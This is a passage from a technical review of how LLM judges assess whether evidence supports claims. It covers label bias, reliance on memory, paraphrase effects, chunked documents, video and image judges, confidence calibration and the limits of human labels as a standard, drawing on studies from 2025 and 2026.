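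The way to correct a judge's errors depends on their cause. Some causes shift the judge's confidence by a similar amount on every claim. This harms probability calibration and human alignment but keeps the claims in the same order, so a new threshold can correct for the shift. Other causes make the judge less confident in particular supported claims than in unsupported ones. This reduces discrimination, and moving the threshold then reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

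### A preference for one label

A judge may favour one answer whatever the claim says. In the simplest case, the preference adds a constant $b$ to the log-odds that the judge would reach from the evidence alone, $s$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=s+b.$$

With $b=-1$, a claim that should get a confidence of 0.60 gets 0.36 and fails a threshold of 0.5, while one that should get 0.95 gets 0.87 and still passes. AUROC does not change because the preference $b$ is the same for every claim. Contextual calibration estimates this preference from an input with no content and tries to subtract it.

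Real judges differ in this way on identical evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three open language models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, giving each model the same prompt and the same five retrieved sentences for a given claim. It also tested an entailment classifier, a small model that decides only whether one text implies another. The labels were "support", "contradict" and "not enough evidence". The table merges the last two, and its figures come from the published recall and error counts.

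| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 97% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 92% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| DeBERTa entailment classifier | 68% | about 61% | about 64% |

The three language models are within three points of each other in balanced accuracy, but Qwen3 rejects more than a third of the supported claims and Mistral accepts a fifth of the unsupported ones. This could reflect similar discrimination with different thresholds, but the study can't confirm that because it recorded only verdicts. The classifier makes both kinds of error more often than Llama, so a different threshold alone would not explain the gap between them.

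Some of Qwen3's "not enough evidence" answers may also be correct. It gave that answer for 289 of the 858 claims labeled as supported, but the labels refer to the whole source text, and the judges received only five sentences from it. On a separate sample of SciFact claims, the five sentences included none of the annotated evidence 6% of the time.

A judge's tendency to accept or reject claims can also change with the material. On summaries of dialogues from one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 59% of the unsupported claims and rejected 4% of the supported ones. On claims written by ChatGPT, the figures were 15% and 26%. Judges can also differ on the same material. Godbole and Jia found that on ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, GPT-4 Turbo had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 53%, while the best MiniCheck model had nearly the reverse. Their balanced accuracies were 61% and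 60%. A threshold that suits one judge on one kind of text may therefore reduce accuracy with another judge or another kind of text.

### Cases the instructions leave open

Suppose a summary attributes the Harrow Street library's closure to "severe" damp, but the passage mentions only damp. A prompt to judge whether the evidence supports the claim doesn't specify how to treat the extra word, so a lenient judge and a strict annotator could disagree and both defend their answers.

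The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives rules for many such cases. Its judge reads a claim, which is one sentence from an answer to a clinical question, and the guideline quotation that the claim cites. The judge can use the question to clarify which patient the claim is about, but only the quotation counts as evidence. If the quotation contradicts any point in the claim, the judge must label the whole claim contradicted. The judge must also distinguish a claim that overstates something in the quotation from one that adds a point the quotation doesn't mention. If it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

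That last rule moves the threshold towards rejection by design. If the annotators had followed the opposite rule, the judge would look too strict even if it read every quotation correctly, and changing the threshold or instruction could bring its verdicts closer to theirs. Having no rule may be worse, because the judge can then treat similar cases differently, which adds noise to the ranking and reduces discrimination.

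In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how much an explicit list of requirements helps a judge. They used 166 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked the errors in machine-written answers, and gave their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, different combinations of the question, the source and the list. The list removed an average of 3.6 false complaints per error-free answer, more than either of the other two inputs, but only the source helped the judge find more errors. On a test of whether responses followed instructions, a more detailed list of 25 error types helped the judge catch 7.7 percentage points more errors but raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.

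### Outside knowledge

The claim "The Harrow Street library lends books" is almost certainly true, but the passage doesn't mention lending. A judge that accepts the claim has relied on memory for the missing information. Memory can also lead a judge to reject a claim that the evidence supports, because the judge believes the claim is false.

Some prompts allow judges to use their own knowledge as well as the evidence. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a verdict based on "the provided information and your internal knowledge", with "support" and "refute" as the only answers. This suits the study, which examines how models weigh memory against evidence. In a factuality benchmark, the same prompt would confuse whether a claim is true with whether the evidence supports it, and would leave the judge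 no way to report that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim.

Telling a judge to use only the evidence does not fully solve the problem. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked judges for a verdict and the evidence sentences it was based on. They deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this up to four times. A judge that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information". The table shows how much of its original accuracy each judge kept on FEVER claims after the deletions. A high figure suggests that the judge was not relying on the evidence.

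| Judge | Original accuracy | Kept after first deletion | Kept after fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |

The figures after the first deletion overstate the use of memory. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim but not every relevant sentence, so the remaining text may still have supported some verdicts. With each further deletion, it becomes less likely that remaining evidence explains the verdicts. On SciFact, Llama kept only 7% of its accuracy after the fourth deletion. It may have memorised fewer scientific findings than Wikipedia facts, but scientific abstracts are also short, so there may have been little text left to cite.

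Training can raise a judge's accuracy while making it less sensitive to missing evidence. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on FEVER claims with their full evidence, its accuracy rose to 96%, but it kept 89% of that accuracy after four deletions from the evidence. They attribute this to memory. Another possible explanation is that they had left out all claims labelled "not enough information", so the model may have learned never to give that answer. When they also trained it on copies of the claims with the evidence removed, its accuracy with full evidence was still 96%, and it kept less than 1% of that accuracy after the first deletion.

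*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests the conflict more directly by swapping the reference answer that judges grade against for a different one. Judges made more errors after the swap, but the increase nearly disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's memory. This suggests that the judges could grade against a reference but often failed to when it contradicted their memory.

Even seeing the question can lead a judge to rely on memory. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged answers without any evidence, and it rejected 20% of the correct ones when it didn't see the question and 54% when it did. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and then mark down anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, by Bakke and Heggelund (2025), Llama 3.1 had no documents, yet it labelled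 only nearly half of a set of claims "not enough evidence" and decided the rest from memory. If the task had been to judge whether the evidence supported each claim, "not enough evidence" would have been the right answer every time.

A model's memory raises its confidence in familiar truths and lowers it in claims that seem wrong, whatever the passage contains. A well-known fact that the passage doesn't support can then rank above an obscure one that it states outright, so a new threshold can't remove this error.

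### Silence and contradiction

A judge may treat a claim that the evidence doesn't mention, such as the one about the library's café, as one that the evidence contradicts. This error doesn't affect the results of a benchmark that counts both as unsupported, but it can badly distort the results of one that reports contradictions separately.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. For a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge, GPT-4.1-nano, labeled 68.4% of the checked claims "supported", 1.2% "refuted" and 30.5% "insufficient". Because so few claims were labeled "refuted", the reported rate of false claims would have doubled if the judge had mislabeled just 4% of the "insufficient" claims as "refuted".

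To prevent this, the prompt allows the judge to answer "refuted" only if the evidence states something incompatible with the claim, not if it merely fails to mention what was claimed. Two of the prompt's three worked examples concern the claim that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that gives the date as 1850 refutes the claim, while evidence that mentions only the school's location is insufficient. Software then checked the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed those verdicts from "refuted" to "insufficient". This affected 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts, so the judge sometimes broke the rule despite the examples.

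"Refuted" was still the least reliable label. A human annotator reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind that used Wikipedia, and agreed with 82% of the "refuted" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" and 94% of the "insufficient". For evidence from other websites, agreement with "refuted" was only 70%. These web figures need particular caution because the sample had just ten verdicts of each kind, and the published 93.3% agreement for "supported" is impossible with ten items. The audit measures how often a "refuted" verdict was right, but not how many real contradictions the judge missed.

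The entailment classifier in the scientific-claims study made this error on a much larger scale. Of 1,025 claims on which the source was silent, it called 531 contradicted and 447 supported. Much of the fault lies in how Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues combined its scores. For each sentence, the classifier gave probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. They weighted the first two by the sentence's relevance, added them up to get $S_{\text{ent}}$ and $S_{\text{con}}$, and ignored neutrality:

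$$P_{\text{ent}}=\frac{S_{\text{ent}}}{S_{\text{ent}}+S_{\text{con}}}.$$

A claim counted as supported if $P_{\text{ent}}$, entailment's share of the non-neutral probability, was at least 0.52. In one case, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the remaining 3% leaned slightly towards entailment, so $P_{\text{ent}}$ was 0.55 and the verdict was "support". Excluding neutral probability was meant to keep four irrelevant sentences from outweighing one that settled the claim, but it also discarded the best sign that the evidence didn't address the claim. Changing the threshold would not restore that information, but a rule that used the neutral scores might.

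Every silent claim in the comparison came from CliniFact, a clinical dataset, and every contradicted claim came from SciFact, so differences between the datasets may account for some of the errors.

### Paraphrase and copied wording

Two new claims about the library show how wording can mislead a judge. The passage supports the claim "Damp kept readers out of the Harrow Street building for more than two years", but contains only 2 of its 13 two-word sequences. The claim "The library reopened in June 2020 with a new children's room" gives the wrong year, but the passage contains 6 of its 10 two-word sequences. A judge that relied on shared wording would rank the false claim higher.

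Godbole and Jia looked for this pattern using ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the document. They grouped the datasets by task, sorted the claims in each group into five bands of overlap, and measured sensitivity and specificity in each band. All five judges were more likely to reject supported claims when the overlap was low and to miss unsupported claims when it was high. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the highest band.

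Sorting claims this way doesn't prove that wording caused the errors, because heavily paraphrased claims often need more inference too, and anyone can easily miss one wrong word in a copied sentence. Godbole and Jia also cite better evidence that wording itself matters. Ramprasad and Wallace were able to change judges' scores by editing claims without altering their meaning.

Judges tend to reject accurate paraphrases that overlap little with the evidence and to accept near-copies that contain a mistake, and no single threshold can fix both errors. With a lower threshold, they would accept more of the accurate paraphrases but also more of the flawed near-copies. Separate thresholds for different levels of overlap might help, if a benchmark had enough labelled claims at each level.

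Paraphrase can leave a judge almost unable to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Kumar and colleagues built a judge from a small entailment model that compared each claim with the sentences of the source. On answers that stayed close to their sources, it found 93% of the marked errors, about as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On summaries, it rejected 96% of the bad ones but also 92% of the good ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52%.

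### Evidence in distant parts of a document

Judges with a short input limit read a long document in pieces. The usual rule accepts a claim if any one piece supports it:

$$A(d,c)=\max_{k} A(d^{(k)},c),$$

where $A$ is the verdict on claim $c$, and $d^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th piece of document $d$. Suppose one piece has the date when the library closed and another has the date when it reopened. Neither piece alone supports the claim that it was shut for more than two years. To a judge that sees only the closing date, a claim of two years and a claim of four look equally unsupported.

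To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran the same judge, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on whole documents and again on pieces of about 500 words. The largest change was on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia. On its longer documents, sensitivity fell from 84% to 63%, while specificity rose from 87% to 91%. Sensitivity fell much less on the other datasets, by only about one point on one set of answers to search questions. Across the datasets, the judge accepted about 6% fewer claims on average.

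They also checked whether the lost claims drew on several parts of the document. For each claim, they subtracted its highest word overlap with any single piece from its overlap with the whole document. When the difference was positive, more than 10% of verdicts changed from "supported" to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, while changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. When there was no difference, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11. A lower threshold would recover some of these claims, but the judge still couldn't connect facts that appeared in separate pieces.

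A longer input limit solves that problem, but the judge still has to find the right passage. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors that Gemini 2.5 Flash found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. On a set of long-document summaries, giving the model the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

Supplying only the most relevant text can also lead to mistakes. When the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it saw the full source. Its false complaints rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer.

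### What the judge needs to see

A more capable judge can't make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents, not far above chance, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The judges differed by only about two percentage points in each condition, although Opus costs at least ten times as much as Gemini.

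Much newer judges did only slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 77% in Godbole and Jia's tests on the same benchmark, although the two studies used different samples. Ambiguous claims and mistakes in the human labels may partly explain the small gain.

Extra material that looks helpful can also make a judge less accurate. On RAGTruth, the judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source from another item. On a set of news summaries, the judge wrongly rejected 31% of correct sentences when it had the article and 70% when it also had a good summary written by a person, probably because it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. On questions with a single correct answer, however, adding a reference answer to the source raised balanced accuracy by about five points.

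## Why judges do worse on images and video

A judge usually receives written evidence directly, but it receives video as a selection of still frames, often shrunk and without sound. The evidence that would decide the claim may therefore be missing, yet a language model can often still guess an answer from the claim's wording alone. Both problems make the judge worse at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, and adjusting its confidence cannot restore the missing evidence.

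### What reaches the judge

Suppose the evidence about the Harrow Street library is a four-minute news video. A caption with the reopening date stays on screen for three seconds, and the presenter mentions the damp roof only in speech.

If the frames are $T$ seconds apart and a detail is visible for $d$ seconds, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

$$P(\text{seen})=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{T}\right),$$

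assuming the detail is equally likely to appear at any moment. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, gave models 32 evenly spaced frames from each video. In the library video those frames would be 7.5 seconds apart, so the judge would see the caption 40% of the time. In a ten-minute video the chance would fall to 16%.

More frames help only if they are sharp enough to read. Martin and colleagues, whose MiRAGE metrics check subclaims against video, took one frame every two seconds for the tests in the 2026 revision of their paper. That rate would always catch the caption, but they also shrank each frame to about 65,000 pixels, the size of a 256-by-256 square, and small text may be illegible at that size. Some of their test claims depended on text in the picture.

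A judge can't tell whether it missed a moment or the moment never happened. If it follows the evidence strictly, it will reject the correct reopening date when it has missed the moment that shows it. It may also wrongly accept a claim that something did not happen. For example, it may treat thirty-two frames with nobody at the side door as proof that nobody used the door, although the frames don't establish that.

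A model that takes only frames can't use the presenter's remark about the damp. Some models take sound as well, but they don't always combine the two successfully. In tests by Martin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was right on 82% of claims that the soundtrack alone could settle, 51% of claims that needed the picture, and 45% of claims that drew on a combination of sources. Guessing would get 50%. The three tests used different claims, so the drop may partly reflect harder material.

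When the evidence is spread over several videos, they also may not all fit in the model's memory at once. For one older metric that requires all the cited videos together, Martin and colleagues started at one frame per second and halved the rate for every video each time memory ran out. After three halvings, the frames are eight seconds apart, and the chance that one of them shows the library caption is 38%.

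For their own metrics they showed the judge one video at a time and accepted a subclaim if any single video supported it. As with long documents split into pieces, the judge then can't connect a closing date in one video with a reopening date in another. The rule also gives the judge more chances to accept a claim wrongly. If its specificity on a single video is $t$ and its errors are independent, its chance of accepting an unsupported claim after $m$ videos is

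$$1-t^{m}.$$

If a judge has a specificity of 90% and its errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of wrongly finding support for a claim in at least one of five videos that don't support it. Real errors are probably not independent, since the judge may wrongly accept a plausible claim on every video, so the true figure would usually be lower. Even so, a specificity measured on single videos will overstate how well the judge does on a collection.

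### Verdicts that hardly use the image

Judges may make little use of the visual evidence they receive. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave judges an image, a question about it and two candidate answers, and counted how often the judges chose the answer that people preferred. The researchers then repeated the comparisons without the image. The table gives the accuracy of four judges on two benchmarks.

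| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no image | VL-RewardBench, with image | VL-RewardBench, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |

The image never added more than about four points, and LLaVA did slightly better without it on one benchmark.

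To find out what influenced the judges, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one with more explanation, context or detail. They withheld the image and told GPT-4o to ignore correctness. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of those pairs but only 26.3% of the rest. The researchers call this 59-point gap informativeness bias.

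In one example, a judge model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in an image. The first correctly said that the name wasn't visible, and the second invented a name and claimed it appeared on a bench. The judge preferred the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show a name. The model could therefore read the image well enough, but as a judge it still chose the more detailed answer.

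The benchmark also has a weakness, because a rule that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would score about 68%. The best judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6% with the image. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Length explains only part of the judges' preference for more informative answers, since GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points among pairs of similar length.

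One remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions, and compare the original answers with the result. This takes about twice as long as ordinary judging. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below the 50% expected from chance.

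This bias may not be the same size in judgements of support. The judges were told to consider depth and detail as well as accuracy, so some of their preference came from following the prompt. A support judge also assesses one claim rather than comparing answers, and splitting a text into subclaims removes much of the extra detail. The comparison without the image is easier to transfer, since a benchmark can run its judge on the claims alone. If accuracy barely falls, either the judge is not using the evidence or the wording of the claims reveals the labels.

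Weak video judges fail in a simpler way, by giving nearly every answer a high rating. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had five models answer questions about short videos and other models rate the answers from 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA, an early open model, gave almost every model an average rating close to 4 on almost every kind of question. GPT-4o gave one weak model, LLaMA-VID, average ratings between 1.8 and 2.5.

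This study compared the judges against a debate between text-only models that had reference answers, rather than against human labels, so it can't show how well they align with humans. Agreement with the debate, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was near zero for Video-LLaVA and reached 0.60 for GPT-4o on its best category. GPT-4o's agreement fell when it read the weaker judges' reviews before giving its own rating. Using only the more reliable reviewers for each category did not restore agreement to the level GPT-4o reached alone.

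Liu and Zhang also fine-tuned Video-LLaVA. Its ratings stayed high and its agreement improved only slightly, which they took to mean that better understanding of video is not enough to make a good judge.

### MiRAGE's first video judge

Martin and colleagues had more success when they trained a model directly on support verdicts. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, for claims about videos, and a text-only model from the same family for claims about a reference article. They fine-tuned both on 1,988 claims, half of them supported, and tested them on another 787. The table covers two ways of posing the task, one where the model answers directly with a word and one where it does natural language inference, which means deciding whether the evidence implies the claim.

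| Judge | Zero-shot F1 | Zero-shot AUROC | Fine-tuned F1 | Fine-tuned AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, direct answer | 41.7 | 53.2 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| Video, inference | 35.6 | 55.2 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Article, direct answer | 83.1 | 85.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Article, inference | 37.2 | 47.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |

Always answering "yes" scored 50 on both measures, which is a higher F1 than the zero-shot video judge's. The text judge did far better, but its task was easier because people had written the article, so it didn't have to work out what a video showed.

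Martin and colleagues attributed the poor agreement between video scores and human rankings to models that were "not calibrated" for support judgements. By "calibrated" they meant aligned with human judgements, so the description is correct but explains little. It would be wrong as a diagnosis of probability calibration, because an AUROC of 53.2 is barely above chance, which is a failure of discrimination. Rescaling the scores can't fix this because it leaves the claims in the same order.

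The paper doesn't explain how it calculated an AUROC of 53.2 from a judge that answers "yes" or "no". If it used only the verdicts, the AUROC equals balanced accuracy, and the probabilities behind the verdicts might have ranked the claims better, so a different threshold could have improved accuracy. If it used the probabilities, they ranked the claims barely better than chance, and a different threshold would have helped very little.

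Fine-tuning raised the AUROC by 22 points, so it did more than shift the judge's threshold. But it worked only with direct answers. In the inference version, the video judge's AUROC stayed near chance after training.

It is also unclear how much the trained judge learned to use the videos. News articles contain details that cameras rarely record, such as the total cost of the damage. If many unsupported claims involved such details, a model could learn to reject them from their wording alone. Training a second judge on the same claims without the videos would reveal this shortcut, but the published results don't include that comparison.

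### The 2026 revision

The revised paper replaced the video judge with Qwen3.5, a newer model. On a new test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the 27-billion-parameter version judged 79.6% of the video claims correctly and the 9-billion version 76.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.1%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the low score suggests a problem other than poor vision, perhaps answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Better vision therefore probably doesn't explain the whole 57-point gap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the larger Qwen3.5 model.

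The judge's agreement with people also rose sharply. Martin and colleagues ranked article-writing systems by collection-based precision, the share of an article's subclaims that the videos on the topic support. They ranked the systems once using the judge's decisions about support and once using those of annotators who watched the videos. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, multiplied by 100, was 21.5 in the October 2025 version and 73.3 in the revision.

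The revision doesn't isolate the effect of the new judge, which is the obvious explanation for the change in tau. It also adds a test of claim accuracy, two datasets and a second judge, CLUE, which gives graded probabilities. The added datasets can't have changed the tau on the original one, but differences in prompts or video settings could have. The revised comparison with human rankings leaves out Qwen2.5-VL, so its score under the new conditions is unknown.

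CLUE judged 74.6% of the video claims correctly, within about five points of Qwen3.5, but its tau with the same human judgements was only 20.0. Either the two judges make very different kinds of error, or tau is too unstable here to measure the difference between them.

The sample is small, with three systems compared on ten topics, which gives three pairs of systems per topic and 30 in all. With three systems and no ties, a single tau can only be −100, −33, 33 or 100, so the published values must be averages, presumably over the topics. If so, an average of 73.3 means that the judge and the annotators ordered 26 of the 30 pairs the same way, and an average of 21.5 means that they agreed on about 18.

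If a judge ordered the systems at random, its average tau over ten topics would be 0, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2\cdot 3+5)}{9\cdot 3\cdot 2}}\Big/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.20,$$

or 20 points on the scale used here. The earlier result of 21.5 is therefore about what luck could produce, while 73.3 is very unlikely to be luck alone.

But the three systems were also easy to tell apart. One wrote its articles without seeing any videos, another had the correct videos, and the third had to find its own. If the annotators always ranked the first system last, a judge that did the same and ordered the other two at random would average 66.7. The 73.3 is within one standard error of that. Qwen3.5 may do much more than spot articles written without the videos, but this comparison isn't enough to show it. Leaderboards also usually have to separate systems that are much closer together.

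Other scores from the same judge agreed less with the annotators' ranking. Citation precision, which checks each subclaim only against the videos that its sentence cites, had a tau of 26.7. The annotators had looked for support in all the relevant videos, so some disagreement was to be expected. Replacing the videos with a written reference gave a tau of −6.7. That method requires no video processing, but it rejects true observations that the reference leaves out, so it doesn't measure whether the videos support the text.

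### Stated confidence about images

A judge that often misreads images and video would do less harm if it gave low confidence when it couldn't interpret them reliably. Xuan and colleagues tested whether models do this by asking them to answer questions about images and videos and state their confidence as a percentage. They measured the probability calibration of the models' confidence in their own answers, not of their confidence that evidence supported a claim.

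The table shows five of the ten models. MMMU-Pro contains image questions from many academic subjects. The video questions are the hardest of VideoMMMU's three types and require the model to apply what a video teaches to a new problem. IsoBench gives the model the same problem either as a picture or as text, such as a function's graph or its equation. All errors are expected calibration errors.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, accuracy | MMMU-Pro, error | Video, accuracy | Video, error | IsoBench as image, error | IsoBench as text, error |
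|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74% | 0.05 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| o4-mini | 69% | 0.17 | 39% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| o1 | 70% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.32 | 41% | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54% | 0.39 | 44% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The video questions show especially clearly that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. All five models were right about 40% of the time, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.55. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and calibration error imply an average stated confidence of about 96%. Its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions.

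IsoBench comes closest to isolating the effect of vision because it presents the same content as text and as pictures. Four of the five models had higher calibration errors with pictures than with text, and Qwen2.5-VL's error more than doubled. This was partly because models made more mistakes with pictures but remained just as confident. In a benchmark with both written and visual evidence, a confidence of 0.9 can therefore be more reliable for one kind of evidence than for the other.

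The exception, o3, is one of two models that Xuan and colleagues call visual reasoning models, which use images as part of their reasoning. The other is o4-mini. OpenAI has not published how it trained them, so the study can't show whether visual reasoning or something else in the training improved their calibration. These models date from 2025, and the figures may not describe current ones.

Xuan and colleagues tried a two-step prompt in which the model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then gives its answer and a final confidence. On the image version of IsoBench, Qwen2.5-VL 72B's calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.37 and its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, but the model remained badly overconfident. The main results don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether models' stated confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

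### Medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties and found that an adjustment could fix one without changing the other. The researchers tested eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on three sets of questions about medical images, mostly from radiology. Some questions were closed, with a fixed choice such as "yes" or "no", and others were open-ended. The researchers compared stated confidence with sampled confidence from 20 runs, and used a language model to mark the answers.

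Every model was overconfident. With sampled confidence, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, but average confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or warning the model about penalties for overconfidence didn't consistently help.

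Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a model's confidence to its observed accuracy, worked much better. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it cut the average calibration error of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on closed questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones. The size of this improvement depends partly on how the error is measured. When each bin held the same number of answers, the errors after scaling were about 0.11 on closed questions and 0.10 on open ones.

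Scaling didn't change the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, because the fitted curve always rises and so keeps the answers in the same order. For InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on open questions, the AUROC was 61 both before and after.

To change the order, Byun and colleagues needed information beyond the confidence itself. They used a method called VASE, which samples ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy that preserves the medical content. It compares the two sets to estimate how likely it is that the answer isn't grounded in the image. If $c$ is the model's confidence and $h$ is this hallucination score, the new confidence is

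$$p=\sigma(a\,c+b\,h+d),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and labelled examples determine $a$, $b$ and $d$. In every fit $b$ was zero or negative, so a higher hallucination score never raised the confidence. Two answers with the same stated confidence can now end up in a different order. For InternVL3-8B on open questions, AUROC rose from 61 to 74.

Across all eight models and both types of question, the average gain was 5.3 points. Most of it came from open questions, where the average gain was 7.3 points, or 10.1 for stated confidence. On closed questions the results were inconsistent, and for one model's stated confidence AUROC fell from 56 to 55. The hallucination score was also less correlated with correctness on closed questions (about −0.2) than on open ones (nearly −0.5). Deciding whether evidence supports a claim is a closed question, so a factuality judge might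 gain little from this method, even though it requires 20 extra answers per claim.

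## How far human labels can serve as the standard

When researchers calibrate a judge to match human labels, they treat those labels as correct and count every disagreement as the judge's error. But annotators make mistakes, follow different rules about what a reader may infer, and sometimes read the same sentence differently. Even a judge that was always right would disagree with some of their labels, so its measured agreement would be below 100%.

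Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and a judge is right on a share $a$ of claims, with errors unrelated to the annotators' errors. With two-way labels, the measured agreement is

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A judge can score above 90% only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

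### Why careful people give different labels

Some wrong labels come from hasty reading. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared trained assessors with GPT-4o on answers that cite web passages. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The assessor marked this sentence as having no support, although the cited passage contained the same claim. Assessors sometimes missed facts in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere.

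Experts' labels can be wrong too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among them, four unsupported for every supported one, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. If the scoring treated "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as one answer, the specialists accepted at least 24% of the unsupported claims and would have scored higher by rejecting every claim. Their task was harder than judging whether a given passage supports a claim, though, because they had to search the literature.

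The rule for combining several people's labels can also change the standard. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) labels a claim "supported" when one annotator marks it "supported" and two mark it "not enough information", whereas a majority vote would label it "not enough information". This makes sense when annotators search several candidate sources, since one person may find a passage that the others missed. If everyone has read the same short passage, the same rule would turn a minority opinion into the standard. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims given the chosen passage, all three sets of labels agreed on 94%, so people can agree well when they see the same evidence.

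### An audit of 14 datasets

Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 claims, about half of them labelled as supported, from their 14 datasets. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim, and at least one model contradicted the human label on 40% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the dissenting model's written reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. People reviewed only the 344 claims that passed all three checks.

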